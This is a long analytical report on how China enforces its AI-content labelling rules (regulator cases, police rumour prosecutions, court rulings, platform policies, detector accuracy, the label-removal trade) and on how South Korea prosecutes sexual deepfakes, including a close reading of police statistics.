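On 28 April 2026 the CAC found that three services owned by ByteDance, one of China's largest internet companies and the owner of Douyin, had not effectively labelled AI content. They were the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, a site that generates images and video.

Regulators summoned the platforms, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details, according to Chen and Cash (2026) in *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*. TechNode described the measure against individuals as "stricter accountability for responsible personnel", which could mean that officials punished ByteDance employees or that they told the company to discipline them. The CAC said the services had breached the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI measures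 and the labelling measures. An official added that there was no room for compromise or circumvention.

No fine appears in the accounts of the ByteDance case. A list of ten enforcement cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例*, suggests that this was not a coincidence. Six of the cases ended in fines, all for security failures or misuse of personal data. The only labelling case involved a Sichuan company whose WeChat mini program chatted and generated images. The company had put no visible label on its output, no hidden label in the metadata and no label on exported files, and it had skipped the required security assessment. Regulators ordered the program offline. A Jiangsu company that resold access to several large models without a security assessment received a warning.

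Regulators have issued fines in other AI cases. In its September campaign notice, the CAC listed fines among the measures it took against AI products whose operators refused to correct sexual or harmful content. Published amounts are rare, but in September 2025 regulators in the city of Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) and confiscated its illegal gains. OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025) links the fine to AI impersonation of a well-known businessman for marketing. The company's offence was apparently using his identity to sell things, so an AI label would not have made it lawful.

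The law allows much larger fines. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum for a company to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, but only for the gravest security failures and for companies that let banned content spread with exceptionally serious results. A cartoon without a caption falls into neither category. A company that ignores a correction order runs a greater risk, though so far regulators have given companies the chance to correct first. A public rebuke may matter more to a business of ByteDance's size than any fine the law permits, and going offline could be worse than a fine for the Sichuan company.

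### Regulators, police and the campaign method

The notice introducing the labelling measures went to internet regulators, telecoms offices, police and broadcasting authorities in every province, according to China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (the name is another translation of the CAC's). In practice, the CAC deals with services and accounts, often through its local offices, while police deal with individuals. Platforms carry out most of the deletions. The Ministry of Public Security worked with the CAC on the 2026 campaign, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*.

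Police also run their own campaigns, and the cases they publish concern false stories rather than missing labels. On 24 November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau described ten cases from the year in *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例*. A man surnamed Ma had generated footage of a glass bridge collapsing at Zhangjiajie, a tourist site in Hunan. Another, surnamed Wu, had shown a night market in Guangzhou under floodwater nearly as high as the power lines. Others had invented a norovirus outbreak, a factory making poisonous rice, and the swapping of a student's exam papers. The bureau said the motive in eight of the ten cases was to gain attention and followers.

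The suspects in three of the ten cases faced criminal coercive measures, a category in Chinese law that includes detention and bail. The others received administrative penalties, which police can impose without a trial. The administrative penalty for spreading rumours that disturb public order is up to ten days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan, or about $150. The narrower criminal offence covers false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents that seriously disturb public order, and carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven if the consequences are serious. Neither provision mentions AI. A label on the bridge video might have stopped people panicking, but police did not mention a missing label in any of the ten cases.

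Police can also use rumour laws against people who falsely claim that genuine footage is AI-generated. In August 2026 police published 14 cases of rumours about businesses, most of which ended in administrative penalties and one in criminal charges. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reported that in one case, a man in Yangzhou had claimed that a company's genuine video of a car drifting was an AI fake. The video's lack of an AI label could not have disproved his claim, because an AI-generated video can also be unlabelled.

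An enforcement campaign differs from steady supervision mainly in its timetable and publicity. The CAC chooses targets and dates, and provincial offices adapt them. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that in the second phase of the 2026 campaign, Beijing's office told platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material, while Shanghai's pushed them to audit themselves and published guides for the public. Zhejiang's officials went through compliance problems with companies one at a time. Platforms then searched for and deleted banned material and published their own notices, and the CAC announced a national total with examples.

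Steady supervision means registration, inspections by local offices and routine checks by intermediaries. Huawei's app store, for example, added a special review of AI services' filings and labels in 2026.

Li Ya, a lawyer quoted in China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), defended targeted campaigns on the grounds that AI develops faster than legislation. A campaign can indeed take up digital swill or data poisoning within weeks. But campaigns also favour volume, because platforms can show zeal by deleting a lot of content, and deletions are easier to count than correct labels. The broadcasting regulator's move to monthly monitoring avoids the rush before a deadline, but removal counts still do not show how well enforcement works. Removals fell by about 15% between October and November 2026, either because people posted fewer altered classics or because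 platforms searched less hard.

### What courts have added

The labelling rules do very little for the person shown in a fake video, whereas Chinese courts start with whether that person consented. In the earlier example, a seller used a doctor's face to sell a herbal supplement. If he had left the "AI-generated" label in the corner and declared the video when he posted it, he would have complied with the labelling measures, which would have given the doctor no say.

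In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court, which hears disputes that arise online, decided the country's first case about an AI-generated voice. The claimant was a voice-over artist whose recordings had been used without her permission to make a text-to-speech product. The court awarded her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), it held that recreating a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights. The artist did not have to show that the cloned voice had deceived anyone.

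In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against an internet user who had made AI videos about a livestreaming host who had died. The videos falsely claimed that the host relied on pills and alcohol and had to stream for 15 hours a day, and the host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation. According to China Daily, the court held that users must check AI content before they publish it, and ordered the defendant to apologise and pay compensation. It also counted against the defendant the lack of sources and the missing AI label, which breached the labelling measures.

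The Supreme People's Court issued wider guidelines on 7 September 2026. They bar people from using AI to create or distribute recognisable digital replicas of others, including cloned faces and voices, without consent. People can also be liable for using such a replica to spread false claims or damage a reputation, or for deliberately prompting an AI system to produce content that infringes another's rights.

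An AI company can be liable if someone tells it that its system has generated infringing content and it fails to act in time. The doctor could therefore notify the company whose app made his video as well as sue the seller. Future cases will determine what counts as acting in time, and the harder question of whether a company must stop its model from producing the same face again or only remove the one file.

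The guidelines also let a victim ask for an injunction when waiting would cause serious harm that is hard to repair. Xinhua gives the example of a person whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. A court can issue this urgent order before it rules on compensation, which helps because strangers keep copying a sexual deepfake while a lawsuit proceeds. The order does not remove copies people have already saved, and it has little force against a website abroad.

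Victims still have to find someone to sue. The hidden label, if its metadata survive, and the rule on verified accounts could help, but a fake made with an open-weight model on a home computer may have neither a label nor a verified account behind it. The police can also punish impersonators, as they did in 2026 when a man surnamed Xing used a public figure's likeness to sell goods in livestreams, but an administrative penalty does not compensate the victim.

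### The censorship objection

Many of the same powers let officials decide what people may say. The CAC's categories include "harmful values" and "distorted cultural narratives", which describe opinions and taste more than deception. The rules on altered classics protect the official treatment of revolutionary history, and even a correctly labelled parody would risk enforcement.

Enforcement has gone further in some cases. OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026) reports that authorities closed accounts over AI-made military stories, partly because the stories undermined morale, which true stories can also do. In June 2026, China banned 11 kinds of online activity in new rules for content creators. Around the same time, police punished two users for trolling a village official over a pair of "gold" earrings (Zheng, 2026, *China bans 11 online activities under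 tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*). The earrings case did not involve AI, but it shows how readily police apply rules on online behaviour to ridicule of an official.

Chinese officials describe the purpose differently. In the ByteDance case, the CAC said it was acting to "concretely protect the public interest" and support the healthy development of AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, argued that labelling restores transparency without stifling innovation. That is a fair defence of labels, which add information to content while leaving it online, but it does not address the complaint that deletions restrict speech.

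The published examples give some support to the official account, since most involve plain falsehoods such as invented floods and bridge collapses or cloned celebrities. But officials choose which examples to publish. The CAC's notices on the two phases of the 2026 campaign, which covered 11.6 million items, identify 23 accounts, with part of each name masked.

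## How Chinese AI services, platforms and users complied with or avoided the labels

By the CAC's own account, the large AI services complied quickly. Yu Yonghe wrote in the article translated by Geopolitechs that they labelled 150 billion items in the first four months and also gave users more than a billion files with labels in them. Most of the 150 billion items were presumably chatbot replies that stayed inside the apps.

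Labels mostly go missing later, when a customer wants a clean copy or a file loses its metadata on the way to a platform.

### Why AI services offer unmarked output

A mark in the corner of a clip can be free advertising for the app wherever people share the clip. But customers who make advertisements or dramas want unmarked video, and Article 9 lets providers supply it. According to OCPL, ByteDance has used this exception very differently across its products.

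ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine, runs a tool for people who make short dramas with AI. The tool points users to an option for unmarked clips and explains there that the law requires them to label the finished work themselves. Since 1 September 2026, makers of AI micro-dramas have had to put a notice in a prominent place in every episode, according to HKCNA's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Producers have good reason to want unmarked clips, because an episode cut together from forty clips needs one notice, and a caption on each clip would get in the way.

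Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video site (Dreamina in English), puts a visible mark on free users' output but lets paying subscribers get copies without one. The labelling measures don't mention price, so the charge is not in itself a breach. But it limits unmarked copies to people willing to pay, which has little to do with whether they will later declare the work as AI-generated. The fee also gives ByteDance a reason to keep the mark on free copies annoying.

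Subscribers' files must still contain the hidden label. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that Jimeng also embeds a watermark in the video signal, which is more than the law requires. OCPL concedes that any estimate of what companies earn from the exception is speculative. The CAC reprimanded Jimeng and two other ByteDance services in April 2026 but never said whether the paid option was a factor.

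The overseas service for Seedance 2.0, the video model ByteDance released in February 2026, produces unmarked clips by default. China's labelling rules don't cover a service for foreign customers, but people in China can reach it through a VPN and post the clips at home. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, written the same month, links China's loose enforcement to competition for users abroad, who expect the freedom that rival tools offer. The article also notes that OpenAI's Sora and Google voluntarily watermarked their video, which weakens that explanation.

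### What the platforms changed

The platforms rewrote their rules in the last days before the measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Weibo gave users a tool for tagging their own AI posts and a button for reporting other people's unlabelled ones, while Rednote reserved the right to add labels to any AI content it detected (SiliconANGLE, 2025). People who post on WeChat public accounts must declare AI material and choose a category for the post, such as news, entertainment or personal opinion (The Decoder, *WeChat rolls out AI labeling rules in China*). Douyin asked users to label every post containing AI material and told them that it could read a file's origin from the metadata (Engadget, *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material*).

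These rules relied heavily on users' honesty, and this proved a weakness when ByteDance released Seedance 2.0. Within days, lifelike clips of public figures had spread widely on Chinese social media. ByteDance suspended the function that let users supply real images or videos as references. On 13 February, Rednote (Xiaohongshu) announced that it would restrict the reach of AI posts that users had not labelled, according to *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026). Reduced reach is easy for a platform to impose, and it hurts people who post for attention.

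Rednote went well beyond the law by forbidding accounts run by AI software, which the labelling measures do not prohibit. Under its March 2026 rules, the platform can ban any account that such software registers and operates, or whose posts the software writes and publishes entirely (Li, 2026, *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content*). Rednote handled roughly a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, and more than 800,000 of them were AI-run accounts.

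Rednote's reasons are largely commercial. People search it for other people's experiences, and AI-run accounts have none to share. Li also describes a grey trade in which operators use AI to make accounts look popular, then sell them or use them to promote products. Rednote does invest in its own AI models, and KrASIA's *Four years after ChatGPT, Xiaohongshu's AI restraint gives way to urgency* describes its efforts to keep them from spoiling the atmosphere of its community. OCPL points out that a platform that earns money from traffic, whether people or AI generate it, may have the opposite incentive.

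Other platforms also moved from labels towards bans, but on a smaller scale. Douyin dealt with 42,000 vulgar or rule-breaking AI items between January and mid-March 2026 and penalised about 14,000 accounts. In December its local-services arm, which sells things like restaurant deals, banned creators from using AI to fake queues and crowds of buyers, according to Sina's *抖音生活服务新规* (2026). Labelling these scenes would presumably not make them acceptable, because the rule bans the scenes themselves. OECD's *Chinese Platforms Crack Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that WeChat and Douyin deleted content and banned accounts over AI material that replaces human creators.

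There is less evidence for Weibo and Bilibili. Weibo upgraded its detection software in early 2026, deleted content and suspended accounts. Yu Yonghe lists Bilibili among the platforms that add notices, and Xiong reports that it removed over 700 AI-altered classics in one week of January. Neither fact shows how often Bilibili viewers see unlabelled AI clips.

### The unlabelled videos that researchers still found

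In February 2026 a ChinaTalk writer scrolled through Chinese social media and found many AI videos without labels. Many showed ancient towns and landscapes that looked slightly wrong, and the writer's mother had been sending some of them, asking "Have you been here?" Other clips on Rednote combined a real hill or building with clouds whose movement was obviously artificial. In early June, after the CAC had opened another campaign, an OCPL writer looked at Rednote and WeChat's video channels and again found many unlabelled videos that were clearly AI-generated.

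Both checks were informal. Neither author published a sample size, a count or a list of clips, and recommendation feeds show each person different videos. Both identified AI videos by eye, so they would have missed any that looked real. The checks show that unlabelled AI videos were easy to find on large platforms five and nine months after the rules took effect, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage of AI videos lacked labels.

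IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a better-designed study, a March 2026 audit in which Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, examined how social media platforms treat the output of AI tools. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, but there were large gaps in labelling for other combinations of tool and platform. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent audit for China. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, points out that little independent evidence exists even for Western platforms.

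Removal totals don't show how widely people complied with the labels. Regulators removed 960,000 items in two months of 2025, but people in China post 130 million videos a day, so that equals less than eleven minutes of uploads. A fairer comparison is with the two billion AI audio and video clips that people made that year, or about 330 million in an average two months. Regulators removed about one item for every 340 of these clips. This ratio is also rough, because many clips are never posted.

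Rednote receives over nine million posts a day, so its total of nearly 150,000 fake posts from January to April is about one in every 7,200. Either fake posts are rare on Rednote or the platform misses most of them.

### Why platforms miss AI content

Uploading a file, like taking a screenshot, can remove its hidden label. Some social media sites strip metadata during upload, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a review of ways to prove where a file came from. Watermarks in the content last longer, but a forger may be able to copy a valid watermark from one item to another, causing the detector to report the wrong origin.

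Many clips never carried a Chinese label because they were made with foreign models. In early 2026, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular sources of funny videos on Chinese platforms, partly because Chinese models avoid subversive jokes. Neither company had to write metadata in China's format. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese platforms also compete fiercely, and none wants to be the strictest.

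For everything else, platforms depend on classifiers and human reviewers. The often-quoted fall in detectors' scores from 91% to 55% comes from *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026). OCPL describes the 91% as a score on fully AI-generated images, but both scores are for partly edited images. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise a side effect of the editing software, and they failed on images without it. Hive, a commercial detector, caught only about one in ten of those images. In an earlier, smaller check, reported in *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), Hive flagged 55 of 100 AI-edited images.

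New generators cause a similar fall. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), B-Free, one of the strongest research detectors, was nearly perfect on images from early versions of the generator Stable Diffusion and much weaker on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Two other papers tested detectors on material closer to what platforms receive. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, often as evidence for false claims. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used about 16,000 clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, generated from the opening frames of real footage.

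| Study | Detector | Score on easier material | Score on harder material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebioglu and colleagues | Hive | 91%, ordinary AI-edited images | 55%, edited images without the side effect |
| *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* | B-Free | 99%, early Stable Diffusion | 72%, GPT-Image-2 |
| Yu and colleagues | PE-518, an image detector the team built | 95%, average of eight older tests | 61%, images that had circulated online |
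| Liang and colleagues | Seven video detectors | 68–99%, older tests | 44–57%, new crisis clips |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Guessing would score about 50% in every row.

Even a small edit can matter. In one case collected by Yu and colleagues, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from an otherwise genuine photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared.

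People do little better than detection software on the newest video. In a study by Liang and colleagues, human reviewers recognised only 41% of Seedance 2.0 clips as generated. The share of fakes caught by one group of detectors fell from 46% to 1.4% when the team simulated the effects of sharing on social media. These results matter for Rednote, which claims to have a "huge human reviewer group" behind its software but gave OCPL's readers no error rates.

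General-purpose AI models are making detection somewhat better. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. On average, the ten specialised image detectors caught 28% and wrongly flagged 12%. A general model can use knowledge of the event an image shows. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had learned that the sign survived.

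Even low error rates produce many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose a tenth of Rednote's nine million daily posts were AI-made and all nine million were as hard to judge as these images. The average specialised detector would catch about 250,000 of the 900,000 AI posts and wrongly flag about 940,000 human ones, so nearly four in five of its flags would be mistakes. Gemini would do far better, catching 540,000 and wrongly flagging about 127,000, but that would still anger many users every day. A platform can reduce wrong flags by setting its software to flag only the most obvious cases, but it then misses more AI posts.

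### Human work marked as AI

Platforms have also mislabeled human work as AI-generated. OCPL reports that Rednote and Weibo users complain the platforms marked their writing as AI when they had only followed a popular template. Digital artists have the same problem. OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), a software-written summary of press reports, describes students whose genuine papers failed AI checks and people who made unnatural changes to their own work to get past the software.

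The best-documented case concerns an illustrator who calls herself Shuixing, or Mercury. Rednote marked one of her commissioned pictures "may contain AI", and neither software nor human reviewers could determine whether she had used it. On 29 October 2025 she made a bet with another illustrator and drew a full picture on a livestream to prove that she could. Her accuser remained unconvinced, and the dispute was never resolved. Qian writes in *Prove You're Human* that such livestreams have become common among Chinese illustrators, who began looking for AI users among themselves in 2022. Qian also wrote the OCPL study, so most of what has been written in English about false marking in China comes from one researcher.

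The labelling measures have no appeal procedure, and a livestream is a poor substitute for one. China is not unusual in this. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which compared social media platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered appeals for human work they had mislabelled as AI.

The effect on trust is hard to measure. In a survey one month after the rules began, 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels and 60% found them helpful in recognising AI content. However, the secretariat of the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards ran the survey, so it was assessing its own work, and it did so before most of the disputes over false marking. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). Users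 may have become more careful, or they may now doubt genuine pictures too.

### The trade in label removal

Xinhua's reporters searched shopping and social media sites in early 2026 and found people openly selling tools and services to remove AI labels. Basic tools cost 9.9 yuan, about $1.40, and custom services cost thousands of yuan. OCPL found free software as well as paid services on Taobao, a large shopping site, and gaps in some AI companies' own products. The labelling measures prohibit supplying such tools for malicious removal, and Yu Yonghe promised firm action against sellers.

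People buy label removal for different reasons. Someone spreading a false story needs it to look real, while an artist may only fear that viewers will dismiss a labelled picture as mechanical. Others want an unmarked copy without paying for a subscription. People who expect a platform to wrongly mark their work as AI-generated also look for ways to avoid its checks, which adds to demand. The platforms' uneven standards help sellers too. Shen Yulin of the Gansu provincial computing centre told Xinhua that content which needs a label on one platform may escape scrutiny on another.

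### Is partial compliance worth having?

Supporters of the labels can argue that most people who post AI content are not determined to deceive anyone. In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI video of himself with a new Maybach. He actually owns a van, but old friends called to ask for loans. A label on the video would have prevented the calls. Even if labels work only on people like Wang, they still prevent a good deal of confusion with little effort.

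Creators can also disclose their use of AI and still attract a large audience. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that one Bilibili account about two cartoonish cats has more than 670,000 followers, although its profile states that its videos are AI-generated. Viewers can enjoy a funny story about cats without believing the cats are real, whereas a label would ruin a seller's advertisement that relies on a fake doctor.

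Surviving metadata can also help investigators. The Xi'an team reported that tracing the people responsible for AI-generated fake news in one cross-border case took 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72. This is a single case, but it is plausible that metadata sped up the search, since the hidden label identifies the tool and the last platform. OCPL argues that perfect detection is unrealistic, so regulators should use periodic campaigns to keep AI disinformation low enough to preserve public trust.

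The main argument against labelling is that the people who cause the most harm are also the most likely to remove the label. Labels may even help them, because viewers used to seeing labels could start to treat unlabelled clips as genuine. Wang told Xinhua that nobody would have believed in his Maybach a month later, but that is true only if the label had stayed on. The rules also burden people like Shuixing, who did nothing wrong. In ChinaTalk, contributor Irene Zhang asks whether labelling is "just a stopgap measure that lets platforms evade responsibility".

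The case for accepting partial compliance is convincing for careless users but weak for fraudsters, whose fakes need a different remedy. OCPL's tolerable level would also be hard to apply in practice, because someone would have to measure how many fakes people see and believe, and the published totals of removals and labels don't measure that.

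## South Korea's sexual deepfake crimes in law, policing and court

Labels do little against sexual deepfakes because the people who share them usually know they are fake and the images humiliate the victim anyway. South Korea has mainly responded by prosecuting people who make, share, keep or watch them.

### The offence before and after October 2024

The deepfake offence, added in 2020, is part of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the sexual violence law). Parliament repeatedly widened the country's digital sex crime laws between 2010 and 2021, after a series of cases with many victims (Yang, 2024, *Amendments to Digital Sex Crime Laws in South Korea*). Cho, in *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites*, reported a maximum of five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $35,000), rising to seven years for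 people who committed the offence for profit.

Prosecutors also had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material. A man who made sexual deepfakes of a colleague and kept them on his laptop could not be convicted without evidence that he meant to share them. Viewing sexual deepfakes was not an offence either, as long as the victim was an adult. *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* (Jo and Jang, 2022) describes a man who put his ex-girlfriend's face on another person's body and spread the result on Instagram. Police sent him to prosecutors but could do nothing about the viewers.

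In August 2024, journalists and volunteers exposed large numbers of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes, a scandal that led to changes in the law. Gong (2024), in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, described rooms with thousands of participants. Members took photographs of women from social media or secretly photographed them at home or school, and many knew their victims. A case at Seoul National University had come to light earlier that year. One at Inha University followed in August, and then cases among groups of schoolchildren, according to 백미연 and 박보람 (2025), in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study for a provincial women's foundation.

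Members of parliament proposed more than 30 bills in one week, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and opposition parties 'draw the sword' against deepfake sex crimes*. BizHanKook's *'Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content'* reported a complaint that parliament rushes out similar bills after every scandal and then loses interest. This time, an amendment passed within weeks and took effect in mid-October.

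The amendment removed the need to prove intent to distribute. It also made buying, keeping or watching a sexual deepfake a crime punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*. The bill covered only people who did so "knowingly", according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024), so someone who opens a file without knowing what it contains is not guilty.

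| Conduct | Sexual violence law, June 2020 to October 2024 | Sexual violence law now | Law protecting minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, if intended for distribution | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | Life, or at least 5 years |
| Distributing | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | At least 3 years |
| Distributing for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years | At least 5 years |
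| Buying, keeping or watching | No offence | Up to 3 years or 30 million won | At least 1 year |

The last column covers a separate law on the sexual protection of children and young people. South Korea's Supreme Court restated the law's terms in an August 2025 ruling (대법원, 2025). A minor is anyone under 19, and the law covers sexual material that shows a minor or "a person or depiction" clearly recognisable as one. Prosecutors therefore do not need a real victim when the figure in the image is clearly a minor.

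The minors' law does not cover every composite. 헤럴드경제, a business daily, reported that a court in Cheonan acquitted a man in his twenties who had paid 20,000 won (about $13) for pictures with the faces of underage celebrities on women's naked bodies. Prosecutors had charged him with possessing sexual exploitation material of minors. They can now charge purchases like his under the wider sexual violence law, which covers composites of any real person.

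Victims can also sue. Two civil courts have awarded damages for sexual deepfakes that nobody is known to have shared, according to the legal blog Korean Law Demystified!'s *The Fear of Being Exposed Is Harm Enough* (2026). It describes a man who used a Telegram bot in mid-2024 to make eight videos with the victim's face. At the time, prosecutors would still have had to prove that he meant to distribute them. In the civil cases, the victims' distress at the continuing risk of exposure was enough for damages.

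### What the police totals count

Police totals cover overlapping periods and use different definitions, and most come from announcements reported in newspapers. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* has the main figures for 2024, and 설's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* has those for a seven-month crackdown. For the year to October 2025, Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) explains the definitions most fully. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* adds the number detained.

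Police announced the newest results on 16 November 2026, as reported in 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*, and 성 (2026), *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박*. An arrest figure for early 2026 comes from ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, an aggregator's summary of a newspaper report.

| Period | What police counted | Cases | Suspects | Teenagers | Source |
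|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2024 | Sexual deepfakes, intent required | 297 | 178 | 74% | Gong |
| January–November 2024 | Sexual deepfakes, offence widened in mid-October | 649 (probably since 28 August only) | 573 | 463 (80.8%) | The Asia Business Daily |
| 28 August 2024–March 2025 | Making, sharing, keeping or watching, victims of any age | Not given | 963, with 59 detained | 669 (69.5%) | 설 |
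| November 2024–October 2025 | Both laws | 1,827, with 1,462 cleared | 1,438, with 72 detained | 61.8% | Financial News and The Star |
| November 2024–October 2025 | Sexual violence law only | 1,553 | Not given | Not given | Financial News |
| 17 November 2025–October 2026 | Sexual violence law only | 1,168 | Not given | 59.5% | 김 and 성 |
| January–October 2026 | Probably both laws | 1,176 | Not given | Not given | 성 |
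| January–July 2026 | Not stated | Not given | 419 | Not given | ThreatCluster |

The 649 cases almost certainly cover only the period after the police crackdown began on 28 August, not all eleven months. By 25 September police had already received 812 reports that year, 367 of them since the crackdown began, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). The Asia Business Daily gives a daily average of 6.98 reports after the crackdown began, and 93 days at that rate come to 649. Adding the 445 reports from before the crackdown gives about 1,094 for January to November. The 573 suspects do seem to cover the whole period, so dividing 573 by 649 would wrongly suggest that police found a suspect for nearly nine reports in ten, when there were only about half as many suspects as reports.

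Police told a forum in August 2026 that there were 1,553 deepfake-related offences in their 2025 crackdown, The Korea Times reported in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. Financial News explains that this figure covers offences under the sexual violence law. The crackdown's other total, 1,827, also includes 274 cases in which someone used deepfake technology to make sexual material of minors, which police file under the minors' law.

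A Korea Herald report says that police counted deepfakes of minors both as deepfake crimes and as offences involving minors. The overall total for cybersex crime can't include them twice, because its four categories (1,553, 1,513, 857 and 490) add up exactly to the 4,413 reported offences. The 274 deepfake cases involving minors must be among the 1,513 offences involving minors.

The 2026 figures have a similar problem. Police counted 1,168 deepfake offences in eleven and a half months, but 1,176 in the last ten of those months, so the two figures must use different definitions. The 1,168 is one of four categories that again add up to the overall total, so it covers only offences under the sexual violence law. The ten-month figure probably also includes cases involving minors. Police compare it with 1,603 for the same months of 2025, which exceeds the narrower count for that whole year. Under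 either definition, recorded offences fell by about a quarter.

The teenage shares differ partly because they cover different groups. In the 2025 crackdown, teenagers made up 47.6% of suspects in all cybersex crime and 61.8% of suspects in deepfake cases. The 80.8% is also for deepfake cases, but from the months around the school scandal. The 47.6% doesn't quite match the arrest totals given at the August forum, which included 1,761 teenagers among 3,557 suspects, or 49.5%. Police may count a person twice in the age breakdown if they suspect that person of two kinds of offence.

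Although teenagers' share of suspects fell, their number at first rose. Police counted 463 teenage suspects in eleven months of 2024 and 895 in the year to October 2025.

### Why the clearance rate rose

In 2023 police identified a suspect in 48% of cases involving fake sexual material, according to Gong. In the year to October 2025 they did so in 1,462 of 1,827 cases, or 80%. A change in what police count could explain part of the increase.

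Including minors' cases makes little difference to the clearance rate. Even if police cleared all 274 of them, they would still have cleared 1,188 of the other 1,553 cases, or 76%.

The new offences of keeping and watching sexual deepfakes could matter far more, because detectives often find them on the phone of someone they have already identified, so police record and clear the offence on the same day. If police cleared every such case and still solved only 48% of the rest, the new offences would have to make up about 62% of the total, or 1,125 cases, to produce a clearance rate of 80%. That would leave about 700 cases of the old kind, close to the rate of reports before the scandal (1.85 a day, or 675 a year). The wider offence could therefore, in principle, explain the whole rise in the clearance rate.

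The wider offence probably explains less than that, because people began reporting far more deepfakes before it existed. Reports averaged about 12.7 a day in the first four weeks of the crackdown and about 4.4 a day over the next two months, during which the amendment took effect. Many of the extra cases therefore involved conduct that was already a crime, and police must have solved those cases at a higher rate than in 2023 for the overall rate to reach 80%.

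Police also became somewhat better at clearing cybersex offences in general. They cleared 75% of those other than deepfakes in the year to October 2025, against 69.5% of all cybersex offences a year earlier. The published totals do not separate making and sharing material from keeping and watching it, a breakdown that would show how much of the rise came from better detective work.

### Undercover officers and detection software

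Since 2021, police investigating sexual crimes against minors have been able to hide their identity online and, with a court's permission, use a false one. Since June 2025, they have been able to do the same when the victims are adults. These powers matter for Telegram rooms because officers have to get into a room before they can investigate it, and because police depend on foreign platforms for account data.

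Officers ran 879 undercover investigations in the year to October 2026, more than three times as many as the year before. The investigations led to 877 arrests, about a quarter of all arrests for cybersex crime in the period. Jung (2026) reported in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* that one investigation, which began in a Telegram chat room, led to a police officer in Seoul. Busan police arrested him on 16 September for allegedly making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew.

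Police can also trace customers through a seller's records. One man in his twenties advertised on social media from 2023 to February 2026 that he would turn photographs of acquaintances into sexual videos. Police arrested him and 112 customers, all men, who had sent him pictures and bought the results. Such customers are easier to prosecute now that buying is itself an offence, because prosecutors no longer have to show that a customer planned to pass the video on.

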